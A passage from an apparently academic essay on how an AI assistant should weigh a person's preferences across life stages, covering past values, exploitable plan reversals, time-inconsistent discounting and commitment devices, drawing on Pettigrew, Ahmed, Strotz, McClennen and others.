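The assistant keeps the farm if it weighs her verdicts from stage 1 or stage 2, but sells the farm if it weighs them from stage 3. Changing the reference stage changes the weights but not the ratings the assistant predicted for her at each age. A point of stage 3's verdict counts for a quarter as much as a point of stage 1's when weighted from stage 1, and four times as much when weighted from stage 3. These weights satisfy the multiplication condition, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the disagreement doesn't come from how the stages weight the future.

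One obvious remedy is to ignore the verdicts of past stages, and the last two columns show the result. The assistant still keeps the farm at stage 1, but it now sells at stage 2 rather than stage 3, because stage 1's verdict drops from full weight to none in a single step instead of keeping half its weight. In the two-sided condition, ignoring the past makes c(b,a) zero, so the product is as far from 1 as it can be. Caplin and Leahy prove a similar result about consumption, that the range of Pareto-optimal plans widens as people give less weight to their past.

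### Whether abandoned desires deserve weight

Ignoring past verdicts doesn't bring the stages into agreement, so the case for ignoring them has to depend on whether they deserve any weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide what to do for themselves partly by what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew interprets this as the principle that every past value gets zero weight in every decision. One decision in which someone is permitted to give a past value some weight would refute that principle.

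One proposed counterexample, which Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin, is a lifelong atheist on his deathbed, whom Pettigrew calls Bill. Bill has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but now he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people think he shouldn't call one, and if his values have really changed, only his past values could explain why. Pettigrew doesn't accept the example, because he suspects Bill still has his old values and is merely tempted to act against them. He compares Bill to Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. Her values have really changed, and most of us would think she may call a priest.

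Brenda's case is a problem for anyone who weights past verdicts by connectedness. Suppose she is in the last of four stages, that each of the first three opposed calling a priest as strongly as she now favours it, and that connectedness fades into the past at the rates in Ahmed's model. Her past stages then have a combined weight of about 1.41 (0.65 + 0.445 + 0.3185), her present stage has a weight of 1, and she has no future stages to support her. Under the rule, her assistant should not call the priest. A defender could reply that the conversion has weakened her connections to her past. If it broke a third of them, the combined weight would fall to 0.94 and the assistant would make the call. But it seems wrong that her dying wish should depend on whether enough of the rest of her psychology changed along with her faith.

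In Pettigrew's own counterexample, Roshni's grandmother taught her in time she could have spent painting and walking in the country. The grandmother, who has since died, wanted Roshni to go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but decides to go because of her grandmother's wish. Pettigrew thinks this is a perfectly good reason. He argues that Blandine may likewise give weight to her younger selves' wishes, because they gave up time with their friends to practise and study, and she wouldn't have a place to study physics without their work.

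An obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that we should think of Blandine as a group made up of her selves at different times, and that each past self kept its values for as long as it existed. This won't persuade someone who thinks of Blandine as one person who has changed her mind. But Pettigrew also suggests that the difference may seem important because we assume that values are beliefs about what is really worthwhile. He rejects this view, which implies that Blandine's present values should already include whatever was wise in her earlier ones, so counting the earlier ones again would be a mistake.

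The diagnosis helps sort the cases even for someone who doesn't share his view. If Parfit gave up poetry because he discovered his poems were bad, his old desire depended on a false belief, and his later verdict replaces it. Blandine makes no such discovery. In Pettigrew's description, her values simply flipped. We have more reason to give weight to a desire that faded than to one its owner had good reason to reject.

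Pettigrew goes further and argues that we are sometimes obliged to give weight to our past values. Under his Beneficiary Principle, a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give some weight to those selves' preferences. The minimum weight rises with the size of the sacrifice. The obligation is stronger if the beneficiary sought the benefit and weaker if she could not refuse it.

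He also has to deal with people who do favours to put others in their debt. He calls such favours investments rather than sacrifices, because an act counts as a sacrifice only if the person expects no compensation and wouldn't get any even if their intentions succeeded. So Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose for herself, but not if she did it so that Roshni would go to university.

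This condition prevents moral blackmail, but it makes the principle awkward to apply to Blandine. Pettigrew first describes her younger selves as practising and studying for the sake of a life in music. By his later definition, that looks like an investment, which creates no obligation. To get an obligation, he suggests we imagine that they worked to put Blandine in a strong position to choose. But then they weren't working for the band, and it is less clear why their preference for it should have a claim on her. The principle seems to give past preferences weight only when the past selves weren't acting on them. It also gives no weight to Parfit's wish to be a poet unless the young Parfit made a sacrifice that benefits the older one.

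Even if we accept the principle, it doesn't support weighting past verdicts by connectedness, because a distant stage that gave up a great deal would deserve more weight than a recent one that gave up nothing. It also doesn't make reference stages agree. They would agree only if a past stage's weight were the inverse of the weight it once gave to the present stage, and that is unrelated to the size of its sacrifice.

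Another difficulty is who may act on these obligations. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objects to similar principles in politics, arguing that people can't throw books into your house and then demand payment. One of Pettigrew's replies is that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. That reply works well for Blandine, who is deciding for herself. But it would not justify an assistant in accepting the band's invitation against her wishes, because the assistant would be enforcing the obligation. The arguments for counting past verdicts therefore give more support to reminding her of what she once wanted than to acting on it for her.

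### Anticipating the later view

People can anticipate regret and let it affect their choices. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2024), in *Past and Future*, model people who care about how their future selves will feel, including how those selves will remember earlier consumption. An earlier draft, *Backward Discounting* (2017), describes a woman of 30 who saves partly to enjoy retirement and partly for the sake of the 70-year-old who will look back on her life. She gives some weight to both her present ranking of lifetime plans and the ranking she will have at 70, which discounts the past.

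This concern makes her save more, which reduces the regret that Caliendo and Findley calculated. But it also removes the time consistency she would otherwise have had. Each of the two rankings discounts exponentially, but their mixture doesn't. Ray and colleagues note that she avoids the problem only if she gives all the weight to her later self, which amounts to fixing the reference stage at 70.

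Suppose she weights the two rankings equally and both discount at 2 per cent a year in each direction. At 30, she gives consumption at 50 a weight of 0.670 and consumption at 60 a weight of 0.684. The later date counts for more because it is closer to 70, so she plans to consume less at 50 in order to consume more at 60. When she reaches 50, she again gives equal weight to her present ranking and the one she will have at 70. Consumption at 50 then has a weight of 0.835 and consumption at 60 has a weight of 0.819, so she no longer wants to make the sacrifice she planned.

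## Plan reversals and losses when the present always sets the weights

The woman who planned a sacrifice at 30 and abandoned it at 50 let each new present influence her weights. The moving anchor goes further by making the present stage the only reference stage, so each stage sets the weights only while it lasts. This is the obvious default for an assistant, which takes its instructions in the present. But it can lead a person to give something up for a plan and then give up more to undo it.

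### The case for the present stage

With a moving anchor, the assistant serves the person who is present. A woman of forty can explain what she wants, correct a misunderstanding and withdraw her consent. Her selves at twenty and seventy can't do any of this now. If her assistant took its weights from either of them, it might turn down her request because an absent self cares less about her present interests than she does.

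Pettigrew prefers to let the weights follow the present self because he worries that equal weights alienate people from their own decisions, and he thinks equal weights are the only principled ones a person could keep all her life. This argument is incomplete because it assumes that no unequal fixed weights could be principled.

Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, doubts that discounting whole selves is the right response to alienation. He imagines a future self who still loves philosophy, has lost interest in films and has taken up competitive underwater hockey. Making sacrifices now for the hockey might feel alienating, but making them for the philosophy wouldn't. A single weight for that future self would discount both concerns equally. Podgorski thinks it would be better to give special weight to a person's current projects. That approach wouldn't justify discounting later pleasure,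 since wanting a pleasant life is one of the few desires people keep at every age.

The alienation argument therefore gives the present stage a better claim over verdicts than over goods. A case from Podgorski illustrates the difference. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will take away his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation. But if Jekyll's present connectedness to his drugged self is less than half his connectedness to the self who would otherwise have the operation, then under the moving anchor he should choose the two-hour one.

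### Two trades that leave the person worse off

Suppose the person in the four-stage life is due to receive 100 units of welfare at stage 3 and 100 at stage 4. At stage 1, someone offers 100 more units at stage 4 in return for 70 at stage 3. At stage 2, someone offers 69 units at stage 3 in return for 100 at stage 4. The assistant uses the moving anchor and accepts both offers.

| | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Weighted gain | Weighted loss |
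|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| After the trade at stage 1 | 30 | 200 | 100 × 0.3185 = 31.85 | 70 × 0.445 = 31.15 |
| After the trade at stage 2 | 99 | 100 | 69 × 0.65 = 44.85 | 100 × 0.445 = 44.5 |

The person ends up with one unit less at stage 3 and nothing extra at any other time. The original 100 and 100 was better by the weights of any stage that gives stage 3 some weight. Yet each trade was an improvement by the weights that applied when the assistant made it. The assistant had no false beliefs and learned nothing new between the trades. A person in this position is exploitable, meaning that a series of offers, each acceptable when made, can leave them worse off at some time and better off at none.

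The possible loss depends on how far the exchange rate between the two stages moves. At the first trade, 100 units at stage 4 are worth 71.6 units at stage 3. At the second, they are worth 68.5, so a trader could keep about 3 stage 3 units for every 100 stage 4 units traded. The rate can fall further in a longer life. When two neighbouring stages are both far off, nearly all the links that reach them are character traits, and 100 units at the second stage are worth about 80 at the first, but only 65 once the first stage is present. A trader who waits until then can keep up to about 19 per cent of what the person originally gave up.

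If the two stages are many periods apart, this share approaches half. The stage that has become present has a full set of memories, which make up half its links, but hardly any of them last until the later stage. When both stages are far enough away, neither gets any weight from memories, so memories don't affect the exchange rate. However, as long as every stage has the same mixture of links, the rate for a given pair of stages only falls, so a trader can't repeat the trick with the same pair.

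Ahmed gives a more dramatic example, using figures he admits are unrealistic. In it, Alice starts with 60 units of well-being due on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she treats a Thursday unit as worth 0.8 Wednesday units, so she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. That leaves 40 on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. On Tuesday, when Wednesday is only a day away, she treats a Thursday unit as worth only 0.2 Wednesday units, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, 10 fewer than she had at the start. Her temporally neutral counterpart, Bob, would accept the first offer and reject the second.

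Ahmed says that Alice would accept both offers even if she foresaw them. This is true if the second offer will come whatever she does. Refusing only the first would then leave her with 70 and 20, which by Monday's weights is worth 86 of Wednesday's units, while accepting both leaves her with 50 and 50, which is worth 90. But if the trader makes the second offer only to people who accepted the first, Alice can keep her 60 and 60, worth 108, by refusing the first, and she will do so if she foresees the second. Whether foresight protects her therefore depends on whether her first choice affects later offers.

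### Plans that never get carried out

A moving anchor can cause losses even when no trader makes the agent any offers. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only one step ahead and never collects its growing reward. In their example, the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent whose weights fell by a tenth with every step would collect 3/4 at the third step.

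Lattimore and Hutter point out that people often use agents of this kind. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same short horizon. They seem to run into serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games keep raising the reward for waiting.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several kinds of weights on a simulated agent. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take 4 points or work towards a 1,000-point prize, which it received after working six times in a row. The agent knew the rules and planned by sampling possible futures (Monte-Carlo tree search). Working at every step would earn 33,000 points, while always taking the 4 points would earn 792.

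With exponential weights, the agent kept to its plans at all ten discount rates. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and more gently later, as connectedness does in Ahmed's model. With these weights, the agent departed from its plans at only one of eleven settings, but at that setting it did so at every step. It kept planning to take the small reward once more and then start working, and it finished with 792 points.

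The approximate planning may have caused this delay. By the formula that Lamont and colleagues give, the agent at that setting should have started immediately, because it should have valued doing so at 100 points and waiting one step at about 89. Their third kind of weights made the agent more patient as time passed but were time consistent. With these weights, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the large one, without departing from its plans.

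Weighting by connectedness can make the assistant defer a plan forever, even without approximate planning. Suppose a course of study lowers someone's welfare by 60 units in the period when they take it and raises it by 100 units in the period after. With Ahmed's weights, starting now is worth 65 − 60 = 5 units, starting next period is worth 44.5 − 39 = 5.5, and starting the period after that is worth 5.15. The assistant therefore plans to start next period. But when next period arrives, it becomes the present and the same three figures apply, so the assistant defers again, and without a deadline the person never takes the course. A final deadline would solve the problem, because the assistant would start at once if the alternative were never to start.

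The person has lost only 5.5 units by the weights of the stage that first made the plan, but they have missed a net gain of 40 in undiscounted welfare. This difference also affects how we should interpret Lattimore and Hutter's bound, which keeps regret small when the weights are nearly consistent. The bound is reassuring about rounding errors, which were one of their reasons for proving it. But if the first stage's weights already count later stages for little, a large loss to a later stage counts as a small regret.

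They also prove that the bound can't be improved much in general. Their example is an agent that gives no weight to the reward it is about to receive and equal weight to every later one, up to some final step. It can start a steady stream of rewards whenever it likes, and each step it waits makes the rewards slightly larger. Its weights change at only one position from each step to the next, but it keeps waiting until there is time for only one reward, so if its original plan would have brought 100 rewards, it gives up 99.

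### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Ahmed uses exploitability to attack Parfit's defence of discounting. As Pettigrew reconstructs it, the argument has four premises:

1. Rational people's weights satisfy stationarity, so the future looks alike from every present.
2. Weights based on connectedness violate delay consistency.
3. Weights that satisfy stationarity but violate delay consistency make a person exploitable.
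4. Anyone who is exploitable is irrational.

These premises imply that weights based on connectedness are always irrational. Pettigrew's example of eventful days counts against the first premise, but he accepts that some people's weights are exploitable, so we still need to ask whether the fourth premise is true. Ahmed states that premise cautiously. He says that exploitability gives us a reason to call Alice irrational, and that she is at least frustrating herself, because she loses some of the future well-being she cares about.

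Pettigrew's first reply is that any change of mind makes a person exploitable. For example, a friend might have spare tickets to two musicals on the same evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket even though you could have the other for free. In the afternoon you come to prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little more to swap. You have paid twice for a ticket you could have had for nothing. If that made you irrational, so would every change in your preferences, whatever its cause. Podgorski raises a similar worry. Most people think someone can rationally start to care more about family and less about work after having a child, so anyone who objects to changing weights must explain how they differ from that kind of change.

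The theatregoer's tastes change during the day, but in the four-stage trades only the weights change. Both reference stages agree about how much each unit is worth to the stage that receives it. Pettigrew could reply that a person who feels closer to stage 3 as it approaches has changed what she cares about, which is also a change of mind. But an assistant that calculates connectedness from its records would make the second trade even if her feelings hadn't changed, and protecting her freedom to change her mind doesn't require that.

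Pettigrew also argues that the damaging pair of offers may never come. It is irrational to choose an option that is certain to leave you worse off than another, but having preferences that would lead you to do so in special circumstances is not the same as making that choice. Most people have no reason to expect a friend to offer them two theatre tickets at prices that would lead to the loss.

No fixed preference would do better in every situation, either. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid paying twice. But if the friend offered a single choice in the morning, with no chance to swap, that person would take the ticket your morning self likes less. So doing badly in one situation doesn't show that changing preferences are worse overall than fixed ones.

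Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose he is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet tall. He will then accept a pair of bets that lose him at least £5 whatever Andi's height. A result that Pettigrew draws from the work of Mark Schervish and others shows that some consistent set of beliefs would do better on average across bets, however tall Andi is, although no other beliefs would do better against every possible bet. He doesn't think an equivalent argument works for changing preferences, because the average requires a fixed standard of value, and the morning and afternoon selves have different standards.

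An argument of this kind does work for goods, however. Suppose that at stage 1, and again at stage 2, the assistant can either buy or sell 100 units at stage 4 for a price of 60 to 80 units at stage 3, with all prices equally likely. With the moving anchor, the assistant buys below 71.6 at stage 1 and below 68.5 at stage 2, and otherwise sells. If it used the midpoint, about 70, as the dividing line both times, the person would receive the same amount at stage 4 on average and about 0.24 units more at stage 3. The assistant does worse with the moving anchor because it sometimes buys at 71 and later sells at 69, which it would never do with a single dividing line.

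This comparison doesn't need a shared standard of value, because one stage gets more and the other gets no less. Both reference stages should therefore prefer the single dividing line if they judge the two trades together in advance. The same reasoning applies to verdicts if we can add them on a common scale, as Pettigrew's formula requires. The gain is small and holds only on average. Many other dividing lines would pass the same test, so we can't use it to decide which fixed weights to use. But the test is a reply to the claim that changing weights are no worse overall than unchanging ones.

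### Norms that apply to one stage at a time

A more radical defence of the moving anchor is time-slice rationality, the view that no rational norm connects a person's attitudes at different times. On this view, we can ask whether stage 1 and stage 2 each chose well by their own weights, but there is no further question of whether they chose well together.

Podgorski describes two arguments for this view by the philosopher Brian Hedden. The first is that what is rational for you depends on your own perspective. Hedden takes this to mean your present perspective, which doesn't include the mental states of your past and future selves any more than those of other people. The second concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy somewhere else. If rationality requires you to keep discounting in the same way, whether the copy may discount differently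 depends on whether the copy is you. Hedden thinks we can judge whether you and the copy are each rational without settling whether you are the same person.

Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, supports time-slice theories by drawing close analogies between them and ethical theories. Pettigrew cites her work on changing one's mind as another convincing argument that exploitability doesn't imply irrationality. Time-slice rationality remains controversial, and Podgorski has criticised Hedden's version elsewhere. He also notes an awkward feature of one way of avoiding the dispute. If we say only that certain weights are irrational when combined with certain later ones, we may have to wait to see what someone does next year before we can criticise how they discount today.

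An assistant's developer or user chooses the rule at one time, before any of the trades, and the rule determines how the weights will change. Even if norms apply only to one stage at a time, they apply to the stage that makes this choice. That stage can see that the assistant will sometimes buy high and sell low under the moving anchor, and that a single exchange rate would give one later stage more on average without giving the other less. Hedden's point about perspective doesn't help here, because the chooser can see all of this from its present perspective.

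His point about identity is also weaker. The complaint about the two trades is that they leave one stage with less and no stage with more. To make this complaint, we need to know which stages the assistant was supposed to serve, but not whether they are all the same person.

### Traders who can choose when to make their offers

Pettigrew's claim that the damaging offers may never come is most convincing for a private individual whose tastes change unpredictably. It is less convincing for an assistant that follows a known rule, because a trader can exploit the assistant without seeing the user's psychological records. The trader only needs to know that the assistant becomes less willing to wait for a benefit as the earlier alternative gets closer. The trader can then sell the assistant a long delay well in advance and later sell it early access, trying different prices until it accepts.

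A pension company, for example, might offer people in their thirties a larger payment at 75 in return for part of their payment at 65. When they are in their fifties, it might offer to reverse the exchange for a charge. Each offer would look like an ordinary financial product. The company would have little reason to design these offers for one customer, but it might do so if it could make one unit, as in the four-stage example, from each of a million customers whose assistants all followed the same rule.

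This is reasoning from incentives, and the evidence from human customers is ambiguous. Ahmed mentions that many people pay for annual gym memberships and then hardly use them, so gyms could be profiting from plan reversals. But he notes that the economists who studied these memberships suggested that the customers were instead overconfident about how often they would go.

Competition would provide some protection. If a user can save and borrow at market rates, her assistant should compare every offer with the market and refuse to take 69 units for something it could sell elsewhere for 71. Her losses would then be limited to fees and the difference between the buying and selling price. This doesn't help with goods that have no market. At sixty, she can't buy back a year she missed with her young child or the fitness she neglected at forty.

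The assistant could also keep a record of its trades and refuse any offer that would leave the person worse off at some time and better off at none, compared with where they started. At stage 2 it would refuse to exchange 100 units at stage 4 for 69 at stage 3. But a trader could easily get round this check by offering 68 units at stage 3 in exchange for 99 at stage 4. The assistant would accept, because 44.2 is more than 44.06, and the person would end up with 98 units at stage 3 and 101 at stage 4. The check would allow this because the person gains a unit at stage 4, but the result is worse than the original 100 and 100 by the weights of both stage 1 and stage 2.

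A stricter check would refuse any trade that left the person worse off than at the start by the weights of every stage so far. It would stop both versions of the second trade. The person would then keep the 30 and 200 that stage 1 chose, which stage 2 values at 108.5. The offer of 69 would have given them 99 and 100, which stage 2 values at 108.85. Because of what an earlier stage had and chose, the assistant would be refusing a trade that the present stage prefers, so the present would no longer be setting the weights alone.

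## Planning and binding when later re-weighting is foreseen

At stage 1, an assistant already has the figures it will use at stage 2. It can see that the person now plans to wait for 100 units at stage 4 but will instead take 70 at stage 3. It can act on this prediction at stage 1 while still using the person's present weights.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguishes people who foresee that their weights will change from people who don't. Those who don't foresee it make the best plan by their present weights and later abandon it, which economists now call naive planning. Those who do can either choose the best plan among the ones they will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning, or bind themselves by removing later options or attaching penalties to them. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends another possibility, resolute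 choice, in which a person keeps to a plan although nothing forces them to.

### One offer and four planners

Suppose the person will choose between the 70 units and the 100 units at stage 2. At stage 1 they get an offer of 48.5 units at stage 2 if they give up both other options. They must accept or decline immediately. By stage 1's weights the offer is worth 48.5 × 0.65 = 31.525, which is less than the later option (31.85) but more than the sooner one (31.15).

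| Planner | What the person gets | Value from stage 1 | Value from stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70 at stage 3 | 31.15 | 45.5 |
| Consistent | 48.5 at stage 2 | 31.525 | 48.5 |
| Binding, for a fee of 0.2 | 100 at stage 4 | 31.65 | 44.5 |
| Resolute | 100 at stage 4 | 31.85 | 44.5 |

The naive planner declines the offer expecting 31.85 but ends up with 31.15. The consistent planner works backwards from stage 2, when the person will prefer 45.5 to 44.5. The 100 units therefore aren't really available, and the choice at stage 1 is between 31.525 and 31.15.

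The binding planner gives up some of stage 1's welfare to settle the later choice in advance. Without the extra offer, it would be worth giving up to 31.85 − 31.15 = 0.70 units to bind. With the offer, the alternative to binding is worth 31.525, so binding is better only if it requires giving up less than 0.325 units. The resolute planner gets the 100 units without this sacrifice, but at stage 2 must pass up an option that is better by 1.0 unit on the weights they then have.

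The last column includes only goods from stage 2 onwards. By stage 2's weights, consistent planning does best, and both binding and resolute choice do worse than naivety.

### Consistent planning as a game

Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's successive selves as players in a game. Each time step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action and ranks the rewards by that step's weights.

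In their example, the first player can stop and collect a single reward of 4, or continue. If the game continues, the second player chooses between two sequences of rewards, 1, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 3. The first player weights the three steps at 2, 1 and 2, so stopping is worth 8 and the two sequences are worth 5 and 9. But the second player weights the last two steps at 3 and 1, so prefers the first sequence by 9 to 6. Continuing would therefore give the first player 5 rather than 9, so the first player should stop and take the 8.

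Working backwards gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player could gain by changing only their own action, whatever has happened before. A finite game always has one. An agent with no known last step cannot work backwards, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the possible actions and observations are finite, rewards are bounded and very distant rewards hardly matter. They cut the game off at some final step, solve it, and then move that step further and further away. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a single policy, which is an equilibrium of the endless game.

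An assistant that knew how its weights would change could follow such a policy without ever reversing it, but there may be more than one to choose from. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that never collects its growing reward because it looks only one step ahead. It has exactly two equilibria. In one, the players at odd steps collect and those at even steps wait, so the agent gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other, the roles are reversed, and it gets 2/3 at the second step. Each player waits if the next one will collect, because the reward will have grown, and collects if the next one will wait, because rewards two steps away have no weight. Here the first player can bring about the better equilibrium by waiting. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how players should choose between equilibria in general, and they consider this another reason to use time-consistent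 weights.

An equilibrium can also be worse than another plan by every stage's weights. Suppose the extra offer gives 31.5 units at stage 1 instead of 48.5 at stage 2. The consistent planner accepts, because declining would lead to an outcome worth only 31.15 from stage 1. But every stage would rather have the 100 units at stage 4, which are worth 31.85 from stage 1, 44.5 from stage 2, 65 from stage 3 and 100 from stage 4. No stage values the 31.5 units at more than 31.5. The original offer of 48.5 units doesn't have this problem, because stage 2 ranks it first.

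Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes a decision tree by the economist Peter Hammond that has the same defect. Shefrin also proves that when people spread a fixed sum over their lives and discount hyperbolically, there is a plan that all their selves prefer to the consistent plan, and it has them consume less at every date before the last. Roughly, each self would save more if it could rely on its successors not to spend the savings.

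Consistent planners can also look erratic, because losing an option they were never going to take can change their choice. When all three original options are available, they take the 48.5 units. If the 70 units become unavailable, they know they will wait at stage 2, so they decline the 48.5 and get the 100. Shefrin reports Hammond's conclusion that no single ranking of the outcomes can explain this pattern. Lattimore and Hutter similarly prove that some equilibrium policies don't maximise reward under any one set of weights.

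Foresight sometimes makes no difference to what a person spends. In an example of Robert Pollak's that Shefrin discusses, a person divides their wealth among the stages of life, and each stage's welfare is the logarithm of what it spends. The present stage then spends a share of the remaining wealth equal to its share of the total weight, whatever it expects later stages to do with the rest. With Ahmed's weights and 100 units of wealth, stage 1 plans for the four stages to spend 41.4, 26.9, 18.4 and 13.2 units. They actually spend 41.4, 28.0, 18.6 and 12.1. The consistent planner spends the same amounts as the naive planner, but foresees them.

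### Locks, penalties and keys

A person who can't rely on their later selves may give something up to restrict them. Strotz chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months rather than nine, which cost him interest he could have used. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, reviews evidence that this behaviour is widespread. In one experiment, animals pecked a key just to avoid a later choice between a little food immediately and more after a delay. People buy tempting products in small packets even when large ones are much better value, and set themselves deadlines for term papers and unpleasant medical tests.

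Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose the person might learn at stage 2 that the later benefit will be only 80 units. Both stages would then prefer the 70 units (31.15 against 25.48 by stage 1's weights), but a person who had bound themselves would still get the 80. An 11 per cent chance of this would cancel the 0.70 units that binding was worth.

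A penalty can work better than an irrevocable lock. Suppose taking the 70 units carries a penalty of 1.1 units at stage 2. If the later benefit is 100, the person will wait and avoid the penalty, because it reduces the value of the sooner option to them to 44.4. If the later benefit falls to 80, they will take the 70 and incur the penalty. With a 10 per cent chance of this bad news, the expected value from stage 1 is 31.71 with the penalty, 31.21 with the lock and 31.15 with neither. But if the penalty were only 0.9, the person would take the 70 units and incur it even without bad news, which is worse than having no penalty.

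Binding fails if the later stage can escape with little loss, and an assistant loyal to each present stage in turn will help it escape. Suppose that at stage 1 the assistant gives up 0.3 units to lock the 100 units, because that serves the person's present weights. At stage 2 the lock holds the person to an option worth 44.5 when one worth 45.5 would otherwise be available, so the assistant will give up as much as 1.0 unit to undo it. If undoing it takes 0.9 units, the person gets the same 70 units at stage 3 as they would have without the lock, but has 0.3 less at stage 1 and 0.9 less at stage 2. As with the two trades, they lose units at some stages without gaining any at others.

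An assistant that predicted its own behaviour wouldn't buy this lock, because by stage 1's weights buying it leads to 31.15 − 0.3 − (0.9 × 0.65) = 30.265, which is worse than doing nothing. A lock is worth buying only if it costs more than 1.0 unit to open. That is hard to guarantee, because at stage 2 whoever holds the key can profit by selling it for slightly less than that.

Strotz begins his paper with Ulysses telling his crew to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. The plan would fail if the crew always obeyed the present Ulysses, and an assistant that always followed the user's present wishes would fail in the same way. A user who wanted to be bound would need help from someone else, or an assistant that sometimes refuses present requests. This raises the question of whether the earlier stage has the authority to bind the later one.

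### Keeping to a plan without a lock

McClennen argues for resolute choice by pointing to the cost of the alternatives. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, consistent planners will sometimes pay someone a modest fee for a result they could have achieved themselves for free. In the table, the binding planner and the resolute planner both get 100 units at stage 4, but only the binding planner pays the 0.2. McClennen considers the objection that resolute plans aren't feasible because people who make resolutions will still choose as if they were starting afresh when the time comes, and so will do no better than naive planners.

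Ainslie's work suggests how people might keep a resolution even when nobody enforces it. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one wanting clean lungs and the other adoring tobacco. One of Schelling's remedies was a rule with a clear boundary, such as not smoking at all. Ainslie explains that such rules could work because a person treats today's choice as a test case for similar future choices, so more than today's reward depends on it.

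The weights in Ahmed's model can produce this effect. Suppose that in a longer life the same choice comes up at stages 2, 3 and 4, each time between 70 units one period later and 100 units two periods later. Judged from stage 2, the sooner option is worth more in the first choice, by 45.5 to 44.5. But the later option is worth more in the other two, and over all three choices it is worth more in total, by 100.0 to 98.9. If the person believes at stage 2 that taking the sooner option once means taking it every time, they will wait.

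If they expect to be patient next time whatever they do now, they will take the 70. Ainslie accepts that incentives alone therefore don't determine what a person chooses. He also says that researchers have studied this bundling of choices less than the other predictions of hyperbolic discounting. Bundling can't help with a decision that comes up only once, such as when to draw a pension.

A developer can program an assistant to carry out stage 1's plan, so the assistant doesn't need willpower. It is harder to say whether the person at stage 2 has any reason to accept the plan when their own weights favour something else.

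Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a person can have reason to do something because it belongs to the best overall course of action they could have chosen. In his example, adapted from Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if she expects help in return. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had her help, he gains nothing by returning it. If he judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he can't sincerely assure her that he will help, and they both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the first farmer has reason to return the help, because giving a sincere assurance and honouring it is the best course he can choose.

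The offer of 31.5 units at stage 1 creates a similar situation. The person will decline it only if they expect to wait at stage 2. If they expect to take the 70 units instead, they accept the offer, which leaves nothing for the later stages. Being resolute gives them 100 units at stage 4, which stages 1 and 2 both prefer. McClennen argues that a later self has an incentive to keep an earlier self's resolution when the resolute plan is best for both. That argument works here but not for the original offer of 48.5 units, where stage 2 does better under either naive or consistent planning.

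Gauthier's argument is also harder to apply when the weights change. His farmer always aims for his life to go as well as possible, and Gauthier sets aside cases in which people reasonably change their minds because their values have changed. With a moving anchor, stages 1 and 2 disagree about what counts as the life going well. Gauthier concedes that because people deliberate from changing temporal perspectives, acting successfully on their reasons can't always be expected to make their lives go as well as possible.

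McClennen describes the relation between a person's successive selves as a fair bargain. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, and so can't respond if the later one breaks the agreement. He looks instead at how plans connect a person's life over time. A plan settles some questions in advance, guides later thinking and creates psychological connectedness. In the four-stage life, a little more connectedness could prevent the reversal. If keeping the plan raised stage 2's connectedness to stage 4 from 0.445 to just above 0.455, and left its connectedness to stage 3 unchanged, the person would prefer the 100 units by their stage 2 weights.

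If the plan doesn't have this effect, Bratman's theory gives the resolute planner less support. Bratman thinks governing yourself over time requires governing yourself at each relevant moment. Ulysses manages his behaviour by having himself tied up, but he doesn't govern himself while the Sirens are calling. Bratman contrasts Ulysses with Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. He can't compare the values on each side, so he could keep to his first decision without acting against his own judgement. The person at stage 2 can compare the options and judges the sooner one better, so keeping to the plan would mean acting against that judgement.

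Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes an earlier theory of Bratman's that tries to avoid the faults of both consistent planning and resolute choice. Under this "no-regret" theory, whether to keep to a plan depends on whether the person would, at its end, be glad to have kept to it and regret having abandoned it. But in the four-stage life, the answer depends on when the plan ends. The person would regret waiting at stage 3 but be glad of it at stage 4, because at each of these stages they prefer the option that benefits them at that stage. Applying the test therefore requires first choosing the stage at which to assess regret.

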